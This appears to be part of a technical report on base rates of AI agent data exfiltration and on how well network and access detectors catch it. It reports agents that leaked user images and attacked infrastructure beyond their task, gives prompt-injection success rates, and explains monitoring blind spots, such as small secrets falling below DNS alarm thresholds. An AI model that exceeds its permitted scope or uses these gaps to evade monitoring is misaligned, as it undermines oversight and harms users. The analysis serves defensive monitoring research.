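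The rates vary at least as much with the agent's environment as with the model. VentureBeat compared results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

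Newer models resist attacks much better. According to *Section 8* of an independent summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, single attack attempts on that model's computer use succeeded 0.43% of the time. In browser tests, attackers succeeded in 1 of 148 environments, compared with 80.41% for Opus 4.6. That result is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Anthropic describes a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external benchmark of such attacks.

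A single attempt on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 20 attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time. The 17.8% must therefore be an average over very different scenarios, including some where nearly every attempt fails and others where one succeeds within a few tries.

These figures are also not leak rates, mainly because every test session contains an attack and most real sessions do not. In addition, some of Gray Swan's attacks are attempts to destroy data or make unauthorised payments rather than steal data. The base rate of leaks is the share of sessions that contain a data-stealing attack, multiplied by the share of those attacks that succeed.

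Suppose 1 session in 100,000 encounters such an attack, and 0.21% of the attacks work. The base rate is then about 2 leaks per 100 million sessions. The example company would have ten exposed sessions a day and one leak every 48 days. At Opus 4.6's success rate of 17.8%, it would have almost two leaks a day. Developers measure the success rate, but the exposure rate depends on what the agents read and who wants to attack the company, and a determined attacker can raise it very quickly.

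### What incident records leave out

Unlike laboratory tests, incident reports describe real events, but they rarely include the total number of agent runs, which is needed to calculate a rate. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*). The rate would be about one image per 190,000 runs if there were 10 million runs in total, and one per 19 million if there were a billion.

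The number of incidents is uncertain too. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed dozens of other incidents affecting outside organisations. The count may well grow, because OpenAI expects its review to take months, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*.

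Outsiders have found activity missing from earlier accounts. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) covers one such search. Another group found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The posts might have gone unnoticed on a busier site or one that kept no history.

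The count also depends on how thoroughly the company searches. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed millions of past model runs. It says hindsight had made it better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. Counts made before and after that review would differ even if the agents had behaved identically.

*AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that CERT-In, India's national cyber security response team, warned in October 2026 that AI agents had accessed confidential corporate data. The warning is good evidence that organisations miss some of this activity, but it cannot supply a base rate because incident counts leave out undetected access.

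Records also differ in what they count as one event. The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face break-in as a single incident (*Incident 1604*) with 12 reports attached, although hundreds of agents took part. The database groups similar events under the first reported incident. This suits a catalogue of failures, but anyone who counted entries to estimate a base rate per session would get an answer hundreds of times too low.

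In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, told OpenAI of 19 separate cases in which models went beyond the permitted scope of one cyber evaluation. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another lab's models. The 19 cases don't give a rate without the total number of agents and actions.

### Attempts come in clusters

Copies of a model tend to fail together because they have the same training and often get the same task. The July incident grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that some of them may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

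Contact between agents made the clustering worse. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that of the agents that had spent at least four hours on the board before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part, so the average rate was probably a few percent or less. That average doesn't describe the rate among agents on the board or among those that never found it.

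Small failures can also cluster. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file, read far more of the computer's settings than it needed, and leaked live passwords. It made similar mistakes across ten sessions. A security team could count these as ten leaks, but fixing one underlying problem might have prevented all of them.

If attempts come in clusters, a period without any is less reassuring. Suppose a company averages one attempt every 100 days, but the attempts come in bursts of 100. Bursts then happen on average once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. A company that watches for a year has a 96% chance of seeing no attempts, and it may conclude that its agents never try to send data out.

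Clustering can help or hurt detection. If 90 attempts arrive in one week and a detector has a 10% chance of catching each, it will almost certainly catch at least one, provided its misses are independent. Investigators can then use one confirmed case to find the rest. But copies of a model are likely to choose similar methods, especially if they can share them, so a detector that cannot recognise the method may miss all 90.

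The alert budget has the same problem. An average of one true alarm a day could mean three quiet months followed by a week with a dozen true alarms a day, when the team has the least time to check false ones.

### The same model in different settings

After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task. OpenAI compared two harnesses (the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and checks). The baseline used the light, generic instructions that OpenAI gives research models. With the production Codex harness and system prompt, the tendency to attack could fall to less than 1% of the baseline.

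OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. The result is a ratio, so the remaining rate depends on the starting rate. In a related test in the Astra system card, researchers planted a tempting but forbidden target next to extremely difficult ExploitGym tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. One percent of that rate would be about 1 run in 180, which is still a lot for a company running thousands of such tasks. Astra made no attacks in the same test, but OpenAI cautions that two planted targets provide limited evidence about other situations.

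One sentence in the instructions can change the rate almost as much as the harness does. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated cyber challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behavior.

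These comparisons concern attacks on infrastructure, so they are indirect evidence about exfiltration. Still, an agent that breaks out of its sandbox to look for answers has usually opened a way for data to leave. A company that applied the base rate from its production coding tool to stripped-down security tests could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

### Monitoring risky workloads separately

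A company that knows which workloads are risky can judge alarms from those workloads separately. Suppose the example company uses the same detector as before and faces 100 attempts in 100 days. Of those attempts, 90 come from the 1,000 sessions a day that run security tests with reduced safeguards.

| Workload | Sessions in 100 days | Attempts | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
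| All sessions together | 100,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Security tests | 100,000 | 90 | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Everything else | 99,900,000 | 10 | 9 | 9,990 | 0.09% |

The detector raises the same alarms either way, but staff now know that the security tests produce about one alarm a day, which is nearly always real, and that nearly all of the 100 daily alarms from everything else are false. They can investigate every alarm from the tests and leave the others to an automatic second check.

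The 89% is optimistic because it assumes that the detector raises false alarms no more often on security tests than on ordinary work. An agent doing security research may look suspicious because its job can include scanning networks and downloading attack tools. If the false alarm rate on these sessions were 1 in 100, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and precision would drop to 7.5%, which is still about eight times the precision for all sessions together.

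Precision would also drop to about 7.5% if the company kept the original detector but adopted a stronger harness that cut attempts in the security tests to 1% of their former level. This drop would be good news, because fewer than one attempt would remain alongside the ten false alarms. A manager who judged the monitoring team by precision alone could think the detector had failed when safety had improved.

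The split also depends on sorting the workloads correctly. The ten attempts in the remaining workloads are now harder to notice, because staff have good reason to pay less attention to those alarms. If a new kind of job turns out to be risky, its first attempts will fall in the group whose alarms staff trust least.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for developers to estimate how often a behaviour will appear in a billion requests after testing only a few thousand. The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries, but a large deployment is risky because a few of its many queries may have a much higher probability than any in the test.

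The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of rare floods. It converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and uses only the highest scores. These scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a much larger sample.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in a billion chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. Extending the straight line then gives a chance of 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 10,000 queries, about 1 in 460 for the worst of 100,000, and about 1 in 60 for the worst of a million. A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not see the behaviour.

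Jones and colleagues could predict several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. At that ratio, a test the size of OpenAI's 54,218 coding tasks would allow predictions for about 54 million tasks, or 54 days of the example company's traffic.

Very small probabilities would be harder to estimate for agents leaking data than for a model producing a fixed piece of text. Researchers can calculate the probability of a fixed text from the model's word-by-word probabilities, without waiting for the text to appear. But an agent can leak a file in many ways over dozens of steps, and each step depends on what the tools return, so estimating the probability for a single task may take thousands of full runs.

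Deployment simulation is more direct. The developer replays a large sample of recent traffic with the new model and counts how often each behaviour occurs. AI Brief (2026), a news digest, summarised results that OpenAI published in June 2026 from about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a behaviour that occurred once in 10,000 conversations might have been 1 in 6,700 or 1 in 15,000. OpenAI also tried the method on 120,000 internal coding sessions.

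A 1.5-fold error is small compared with the other uncertainties, because it changes the precision of a rare alarm by about the same factor. The larger problem is that counting cannot measure behaviour too rare to appear in the sample. Zero cases in 1.3 million conversations would put the rate below about 1 in 430,000. That would be a useful upper limit for careless leaks, but it is still more than 200 times the example company's base rate of 1 in 100 million.

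Both methods also assume that future work will resemble the sample. A forecast from ordinary coding tasks could hardly have predicted the July incident, which depended on impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and a shared server through which the agents found one another. A company that gives its agents a new tool or a new kind of job therefore needs a new forecast, and should probably treat the new workload as risky until it has one.

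## Laboratory tests of network detectors

The precision formula uses a detection rate and a false alarm rate as well as a base rate. Published figures for these two rates mostly come from laboratory benchmarks, where many detectors score above 99%. Such scores can show that software is able to distinguish attack traffic from innocent traffic, but a company can't use them to predict how many alarms it would get in a day, because that depends on its own traffic.

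### How a benchmark works

A tester starts with a recording of network traffic in which every connection is labelled as innocent or as part of an attack. The innocent traffic sometimes comes from a real network. More often, scripts imitate people browsing, sending email and copying files, because real traffic contains private data and nobody can be sure that all of it is innocent. The attacks usually come from running known attack tools against test machines.

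Software then reduces each connection to a row of numbers, such as its duration, its packet and byte counts, and the gaps between packets. The tester trains the detector on some of the rows, often 70%, and tests it on the rest.

Papers usually report precision and recall (another name for the detection rate). They may also report accuracy, the share of all judgements that were correct, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Precision, F1 and accuracy depend on the proportion of attacks in the test data, which the dataset's builders choose.

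### The DARPA evaluations and McHugh's critique

The 1998 DARPA evaluation was the first of a series that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran, and it supplied the example detectors for some of the cost calculations above. The laboratory simulated an Air Force base, recorded the traffic at its boundary and inserted about 300 attacks into ten weeks of data. Developers received seven weeks of training data with the attacks labeled, then ran their own systems on separate test data.

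*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) examines the published record of these evaluations. False alarms come only from background traffic, and McHugh found no evidence that the synthetic background would trigger as many as real traffic does. The laboratory had checked, for example, that words appeared in its simulated emails about as often as in real ones. But real networks also carry a lot of garbage, such as when badly written software suddenly sends a flood of packets that looks just like an attack. As far as McHugh could tell, the simulation left out this kind of traffic.

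The simulated base also had very little network traffic. On the four days that McHugh sampled, traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, supposedly for hundreds of workstations, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. Lincoln Laboratory reported false alarms per day, which depend on the amount of traffic. McHugh estimated that the same detectors might raise ten to a hundred times as many on a network running at megabit speeds. He pointed out that anyone could produce any daily figure by changing the timestamps on the recording, so a daily figure should be reported with the traffic rate.

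McHugh also had doubts about the attacks. Most of them targeted the same few machines, so a developer could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the rest, although McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this. The evaluation also counted results by session, even for detectors that judge single packets or look for patterns across several sessions. McHugh argued that results should instead be counted by whatever unit of data the detector used to make its decision.

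Three Lincoln Laboratory researchers later joined colleagues at NIST to review the field. In *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, Mell, Hu and colleagues concluded that there was no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous way to test these systems.

### Fourteen attacks that look like half a million

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded CIC-IDS2017, one of the most popular later datasets, over five days. Its users have reported many errors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, wrongly assembled connections, inconsistent timestamps and bad labels, among other errors. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen used the dataset as a case study in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, and several groups have since released repaired versions. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites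 a 2024 analysis that found six recurring design faults across seven popular benchmarks, including a lack of variety and ambiguous labels.

Even with perfect labels, CIC-IDS2017 would contain less evidence than its size suggests. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) lists 556,556 attack connections in the dataset, but they come from only 14 attack campaigns, one of which supplies 128,025 of them. If each campaign counts as one test, a detector that caught all 14 would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that it catches at least 81% of similar campaigns. About two thirds of the attack connections belong to floods meant to overwhelm a server. The dataset has no label for exfiltration.

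The usual random split puts connections from the same campaign in both the training data and the test data, so a detector can score well by recognising an attack it has already seen. Campos first ran this usual test with a random forest, a standard classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and got an F1 of 0.997. He then tested on each campaign in turn after training only on the others, and the best F1 fell to 0.596.

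On a corrected version of the dataset, the best F1 in the stricter test was 0.949, so bad data caused much of the drop. The corrected version also kept only successful attacks, which may have made the task easier. The stricter test is much closer to what egress monitoring has to do, since an agent may improvise a method not in the training data.

Campos also found that a classifier was surprisingly good at detecting cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page, on a 2018 dataset from the same institute. The evidence for this attack is in the content of web requests, but the dataset contains only connection statistics. Campos suspects the classifier learned some quirk of how the researchers staged the attack, such as the packet timing. It would probably miss the same attack on another network.

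### Moving a detector to another network

A tester can look for such quirks by training on one dataset and testing on another. Campos did this with the 2017 and 2018 datasets, which share many attack types but come from different networks. When trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data, the random forest caught 68% of attack connections, and XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, caught 24%.

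Other 2026 papers describe similar losses. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites drops of up to 30 percentage points in F1 between datasets of industrial device traffic. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest had the best score when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but its score dropped sharply when they came from different ones. The two datasets shared only seven measurements, so some of the loss came from missing information rather than the change of network.

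### Benchmark scores at a realistic base rate

In CIC-IDS2017, about one connection in five is part of an attack. The random forest in the usual test detected 99.7% of attack connections, with a precision of 99.6%. Across the whole dataset, those rates would produce about 2,200 false alarms among 2.27 million innocent connections, a false alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000.

A base rate of 1 in 100,000 connections is more realistic, though probably still too high. In the agent traffic collected for *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a run averages 89 connections, so one bad connection in about every 1,100 runs would give this base rate. The table applies it to four of Campos's results. The false alarm rates and the last column are calculated from his published figures.

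| Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, 2017 data (random forest) | 99.7% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 1% |
| Unseen campaigns, 2017 data (XGBoost) | 47% | 2.9% | 80% | 0.02% |
| Unseen campaigns, corrected 2017 data (XGBoost) | 91% | 0.3% | 99% | 0.3% |
| Trained on 2017 data, tested on 2018 data (random forest) | 68% | 11% | 90% | 0.006% |

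The detector in the last row flagged one innocent connection in nine, but its precision in the test was 90% because 58% of the test connections were attacks. At the lower base rate, only about one alarm in 16,000 would be true.

Few of these benchmarks include data theft, but *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) tests a system for detecting it on I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. The system first identifies I2P traffic, then tries to separate exfiltration from legitimate use. In the second stage, it caught 92.85% of the exfiltration and wrongly flagged 12.57% of the legitimate traffic. About 68% of the I2P traffic in the test was exfiltration, so roughly 94% of the alarms were true. If only 1% of the traffic were exfiltration, about 7% of the alarms would be true at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

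The labels in this test are a bigger problem than the base rate. The researchers counted file transfers as exfiltration and web browsing as legitimate, so the second stage learned to tell file transfers from browsing. The test did not measure whether the system could tell a stolen file from one that someone was allowed to send.

The first stage looks more useful, at least in a sandbox where no agent has reason to use I2P. Its false alarm rate is 0.006%, or 60 per million ordinary connections. The paper gives this as six to eight alerts an hour, which implies a network with roughly three million connections a day. At 89 connections per session, the example company would get about 5,300 false alarms a day from the same software.

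### Why anomaly detectors rarely reached working networks

By 2010, researchers had published a great deal on detectors that learn normal traffic and flag departures from it, but few organisations used them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful new ones. Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in recommending books, because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed intrusion may do far more damage. Traffic also varies so much from hour to hour and from site to site that it is hard to define what is normal.

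Sommer and Paxson also described a semantic gap. A detector can report that a connection is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is harmful. An agent that uploads a large file to a new address is behaving unusually, but its user may have asked for the upload. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning for this work to aim at a narrow, well-defined threat and to understand what their detector was responding to.

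Ten years later, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined how common such problems were in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten errors, giving it the benefit of the doubt, and a third reviewer settled disputes. Every paper had at least three of the errors.

The most common error was unrepresentative data, which affected at least part of the work in 90% of the papers. In 73%, training used information that a real detector would not have had, often from the test data. More than half of the papers relied only on laboratory tests, used unsuitable performance measures, or did not properly consider how an attacker might fool the detector. The other errors were inaccurate labels, reliance on irrelevant quirks of the data, settings tuned on the test data, weak comparison methods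 and the base-rate fallacy.

The reviewers found the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% of the papers, but they counted it only when a paper misinterpreted its results. If a paper left out the figures a reader would need, they counted that under unsuitable performance measures. Of the 49 reviewed authors who answered a survey, 77% agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security papers. The sample covers many kinds of security research and includes only four papers on network intrusion, so the percentages are a rough guide to this field at best.

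Arp and colleagues also retested a detector called Kitsune, which takes 115 measurements for each packet and feeds them to a set of neural networks trained on normal traffic. They used a two-hour recording of traffic on a small network of PCs and smart devices, part of it made during an infection by the Mirai botnet. For comparison, they wrote a rule that only counted packets in a ten-second window and raised an alarm if the number was unusually high or low. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, Kitsune caught 88% of the malicious packets and the rule caught 99.6%.

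The rule did so well because the attack was very easy to spot. Packet counts jumped when it began, and all the benign traffic seemed to stop. Traffic from a real infection would probably be a tiny share of the total, and Arp and colleagues do not suggest that their rule would catch it. But if a simple packet counter can pass a test, passing it is no reason to choose a more complicated detector. Anyone testing a monitor meant to detect weight theft could run the same check with a rule that only adds up uploaded bytes.

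### Recognising encrypted traffic by size and timing

A classifier can learn the pattern of packet sizes, directions and timing that a website or program tends to produce, even in encrypted traffic. Researchers call this fingerprinting and have mostly studied it as a privacy threat, because an eavesdropper could use it to work out which sites someone visits. An organisation can use the same patterns to monitor its own network.

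In a "closed-world" test, every visit is to one of the sites the classifier learned. The classifier only has to pick the best match, which is much easier than deciding whether there is a match at all. An "open-world" test adds visits to other sites. Arp and colleagues note that researchers have evaluated many fingerprinting methods only in closed worlds and over short periods.

In an open world, precision falls as unrelated traffic grows, for the same reason it falls when attempts become rarer. With a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%, about half of the alarms are true if there are 100 unrelated visits for every relevant one, and about 9% are true if there are 1,000. The false alarm rate may well rise too, because a wider variety of unrelated sites makes it more likely that some resemble the one the classifier is meant to detect.

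Traffic to and from language models has recognisable patterns too. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with agents that staff run without permission, summarises several results. Researchers have inferred the topic of 53% of a chatbot's encrypted responses. In a large benchmark, identification of the model in use reached 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for the different models). AgentPrint, introduced in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), achieved an F1 of 0.866 at identifying which agent had produced a traffic recording.

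These methods could help a company find agents it did not know about. They are less useful for deciding whether a known agent is stealing something, since an approved coding agent has the same fingerprint whether or not it is uploading a password. The results also may not carry over to working networks. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), which examines whether an observer can infer the task of a team of agents, cites earlier fingerprinting research in which changing network conditions and active defences undermined laboratory results.

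### What traffic from AI agents looks like

Very little public data exists on the network traffic of AI agents. Li and colleagues believe that ANT, published in October 2026, is the first dataset devoted to agents running on a user's side of the network. It contains 3,114 runs of 20 tasks by five combinations of agent software (including Claude Code and Codex) and model. The researchers gave each task its own isolated network and recorded every packet along with the agent's log.

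The recordings give some idea of normal agent traffic. Runs in which agents assessed scientific evidence averaged about 10 megabytes of traffic in both directions, while coding and data-analysis runs averaged about 65. Some activity does not appear as a separate connection. When Claude Code searches the web, for example, it sends the request to the model provider, which runs the search, so a monitor records only more traffic to the provider. If Claude Code then opens a page itself, the monitor records a name lookup and a download.

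Li and colleagues tested 13 existing detectors on 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones. The runs covered 20 tasks, three of which were malicious: writing attack code, trying to escape from a restricted Python environment, and attacking a deliberately vulnerable web shop. The detectors could use packet sizes, directions, timing and headers, but not the addresses.

All 13 detectors had an accuracy above 90%, but this shows very little because 189 of the 209 runs were harmless. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 90.4%. One detector, AWF, got the same score while catching three of the 20 malicious runs. Seven of the 13 caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

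Detection depended heavily on the type of misuse. Four detectors caught nearly all the attacks on the web shop but none of the attempts to write attack code or escape the Python environment. Attacking a website involves scanning and repeated probing, which changes the traffic. Writing harmful code produces much the same traffic as writing harmless code, since the difference is in the encrypted text. Some other detectors did fairly well on all three tasks, so even the less visible kinds of misuse seem to leave some trace in the traffic, perhaps because the agent keeps retrying and calling the model again.

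A detector called Deep Fingerprinting caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and raised two false alarms, a precision of 89%. If 1 run in 10,000 were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.8%. A million sessions a day would then produce about 10,600 false alarms.

Five other detectors raised no false alarms in the 189 harmless runs. By the 3/n rule, this only shows that their false-alarm rates are below about 1.6%, which at the example company could mean anything from no false alarms to about 16,000 a day. These five were also among the detectors that missed most of the misuse, catching between four and six of the 20 malicious runs.

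The scores may also be too high. The 3,114 runs cover only 659 distinct problems, and the researchers split each task's runs at random, so different runs of the same problem could appear in both the training and the test data. Campos found the same weakness in older benchmarks. Holding out whole tasks would better measure how the detectors perform on new tasks.

None of the tasks in ANT is exfiltration as such. A direct test would compare runs in which an agent uploads a file with permission to runs in which it uploads a similar file without permission. If both uploads went to the same service, their encrypted traffic could be practically identical, and then no classifier could separate them by packet size and timing alone. The monitor would also need information about the file's contents or what the user had asked the agent to do.

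## Detectors measured on live networks

Some organisations have run detectors on their own traffic for months or years and counted the alarms. These studies use real innocent traffic, so they avoid the benchmarks' worst fault. We can also compare their counts with what the example company needs. For half of its alarms to be true, its false alarm rate must be about 9 per billion agent sessions. At 1,000 sessions a day on each machine, that is 0.9 false alarms per 100,000 machine-days.

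### How much could be leaving through name lookups

Nearly every network lets its machines look up site names, and some lookups reach servers run by outsiders, so lookups can carry information out. In *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013) calculated an upper limit on how much information each machine could have sent to each domain in a day, rather than trying to recognise suspicious lookups. They raised an alarm if that limit was above 4 kilobytes.

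The calculation uses ordinary file compression. Software gathers all the lookups that one machine made under one domain that day, then compresses the names, the types of record requested and the gaps between lookups. Because the compression is lossless, the output contains everything needed to rebuild the sequence, so its size is an upper limit on the information in the sequence. A machine that looks up the same three names all day produces a tiny file. The software tries several compressors and keeps the smallest result, which is still an upper limit. When Paxson and colleagues planted test transfers of known size, the estimates were 5% to 11% too high.

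Cruder measures raise far more alarms because harmless lookups can be very strange. On one day at a national laboratory, 76,523 lookups had names of at least 100 characters, and antivirus, backup and music software produced names that look like gibberish. A detector that only added up the length of each machine's lookups to a domain raised 200 times as many alarms.

The study covers 230 billion lookups. Three of its sites recorded which machine made each lookup, for between three and seven years. In a typical week, an industrial laboratory with about 10,000 active machines had 2.0 new domains to investigate, the national laboratory with 6,800 had 1.1, and a supercomputer centre with 1,300 had 0.15. That is 1.6 to 2.9 alarms per 100,000 machine-days, roughly two to three times the rate the example company needs. The industrial laboratory's alarms come to 6 per billion lookups, which is below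 the required 9 per billion only because it counts lookups instead of sessions.

The rate is this low partly because analysts keep a list of domains they have cleared, and those domains raise no further alarms. In the first week, when the list was still short, the three sites had 16, 5 and 3 domains to check.

Over the whole period, the three sites flagged 833 domains. Two were hidden channels, which staff at the national laboratory had set up to get free internet access at WiFi hotspots. Four others involved malware, and 41 remained unexplained. The confirmed channels and malware cases together made up less than 1% of the alarms, but investigating one or two a week is a small burden. The study's other 57 confirmed channels came from a feed that merged traffic from more than 100 sites, and most of these channels belonged to products for evading censorship or getting free WiFi.

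The guarantee applies separately to each machine-domain pair, so it doesn't limit the total a machine can send across domains. Sending a terabyte of weights to one domain at 4 kilobytes a day would take more than half a million years, but a 40-byte key is far too small to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold to 256 bytes would multiply the analysts' work by about 50.

A daily calculation also raises the alarm late. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai, 2023) describes a method that estimates the information going to each domain as the lookups arrive. On more than 250 billion real lookups, it could detect transfers as slow as 0.7 bytes a second, with a false-positive alert rate below 0.004. The method responds faster but is less sensitive, since 0.7 bytes a second adds up to about 60 kilobytes a day, 15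 times the older threshold.

### Ranking machines by outgoing volume

Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues (2016) looked at uploads instead, in *Analysis of high volumes of network traffic for Advanced Persistent Threat detection*. They used five months of connection records from a network of about 10,000 machines, which produced 140 million records a day. Their software counts the megabytes each machine uploads, the connections it opens and the outside addresses it contacts in a day. It then scores the machine on how far these counts are from other machines' counts, how much they have changed from the machine's previous two weeks, and how unusual the direction of the change is. An analyst checks either the 50 or the 5 highest-scoring machines each day.

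Marchetti and colleagues chose a ranking because fixed thresholds work badly on such uneven traffic. In one day, the network's machines contacted about two million outside addresses exactly once, so an unfamiliar destination is weak evidence of an attack. Much of this variety comes from cloud providers, which they could not exempt because attackers use cloud accounts too.

The study reports no real thefts. To estimate detection, the researchers added artificial uploads to the records of seven machines each day, ranging from very quiet to very busy. The table shows the median rank of the machine with added uploads over 140 days and, for comparison, a simple ranking by megabytes uploaded.

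| Planted upload | Typical machine, their score | Typical machine, plain ranking | Busy machine (95th percentile), their score | Busy machine, plain ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MB | 117.5 | 323 | 225 | 129.5 |
| 500 MB | 17 | 53.5 | 48.5 | 51 |
| 10 GB | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The score clearly improves on the plain ranking for a typical machine, but it can do worse for a busy one. The medians support the claim that a machine uploading 500 megabytes a day would be among the top 50 on at least half of the days. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that its approach would always detect such an upload.

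Listing 50 of 10,000 machines each day gives a false alarm rate of 0.5% per machine-day, or 500 per 100,000 machine-days. Listing only five lowers the rate to 50 per 100,000. The list is the same length every day, even when nothing is wrong.

### Unusual access at Google

Since 2018, Google has used a system called Facade (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) to find staff who abuse their access or whose accounts someone else has taken over. Facade gives a score to each event in which someone opens a document, a database table or an internal site, but it doesn't monitor egress. It scores about 10 billion events a year after simplification. A model compares the person's colleagues, as shown by meetings, code reviews and reporting lines, with the people who have opened the same item before. The event gets a high score if the two groups have little in common.

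In a test, 15 Google employees volunteered to spend two weeks trying to reach sensitive material outside their normal work, such as plans for unreleased hardware. They chose their own methods and targets. The most suspicious of their roughly 1,000 actions ranked within the top 3 per million events. Even at this extremely low false alarm rate, Google would have to check about 80 events a day to find that one action. Finding actions against most of the volunteers' targets would take thousands of checks a day, which Kantchelian and colleagues considered too expensive.

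Facade therefore ranks people as well as events. It first discards events shared by several people with similar colleagues, which cut false alarms from internal web requests by a factor of more than 20. It then pools each person's remaining events from the last seven days, groups similar actions, and adds up the highest score in each group, so opening the same page a hundred times counts about as much as opening it once. It skips anyone analysts have checked in the past week. With ten checks a day, analysts would find three or four of the 15 volunteers, assuming they recognise an attacker when they check one.

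Ten checks a day among more than 100,000 people is a false alarm rate below 10 per 100,000 person-days. The detection rate of 20% to 27% is much less certain because, with only 15 volunteers, the true rate could be from about 4% to 55%. Ten checks a day for two weeks is 140 checks, and at most about 3% of them would find an attacker, even with 15 attackers active at once.

The system has had real finds too. In its first weeks, it uncovered multiple malicious events that nobody had suspected, including early-stage reconnaissance.

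### Suspicious logins at Dropbox

An intruder who takes over one laptop often has to move to other machines before reaching anything valuable. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) looked for this movement in 784 million logins between 2,327 machines inside Dropbox over 15 months. They first removed logins from print jobs, automatic synchronisation and other low-risk activity, which left 3.5 million, less than 0.5% of the total.

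Hopper looks for a chain of logins in which someone switches to another person's credentials and then reaches a machine they have not used recently. When the records don't show clearly whether a switch happened, Hopper scores how rare the chain is and raises an alarm only for the most suspicious chains, according to a daily alarm budget the security team chooses.

Over 396 days, Hopper raised 3,560 false alarms, about nine a day. This is 1.2 per 1,000 logins left after filtering, 5 per million logins before filtering, or about 390 per 100,000 machine-days. An earlier detector that looked for unusual logins in general raised almost eight times as many false alarms when set to catch the same number of attacks.

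Hopper caught 309 of 327 attacks. Software generated 326 of them, and Dropbox's red team, staff who simulate attacks, carried out the other one. Dropbox knew of no real attack of this kind in the data.

### Results since 2025

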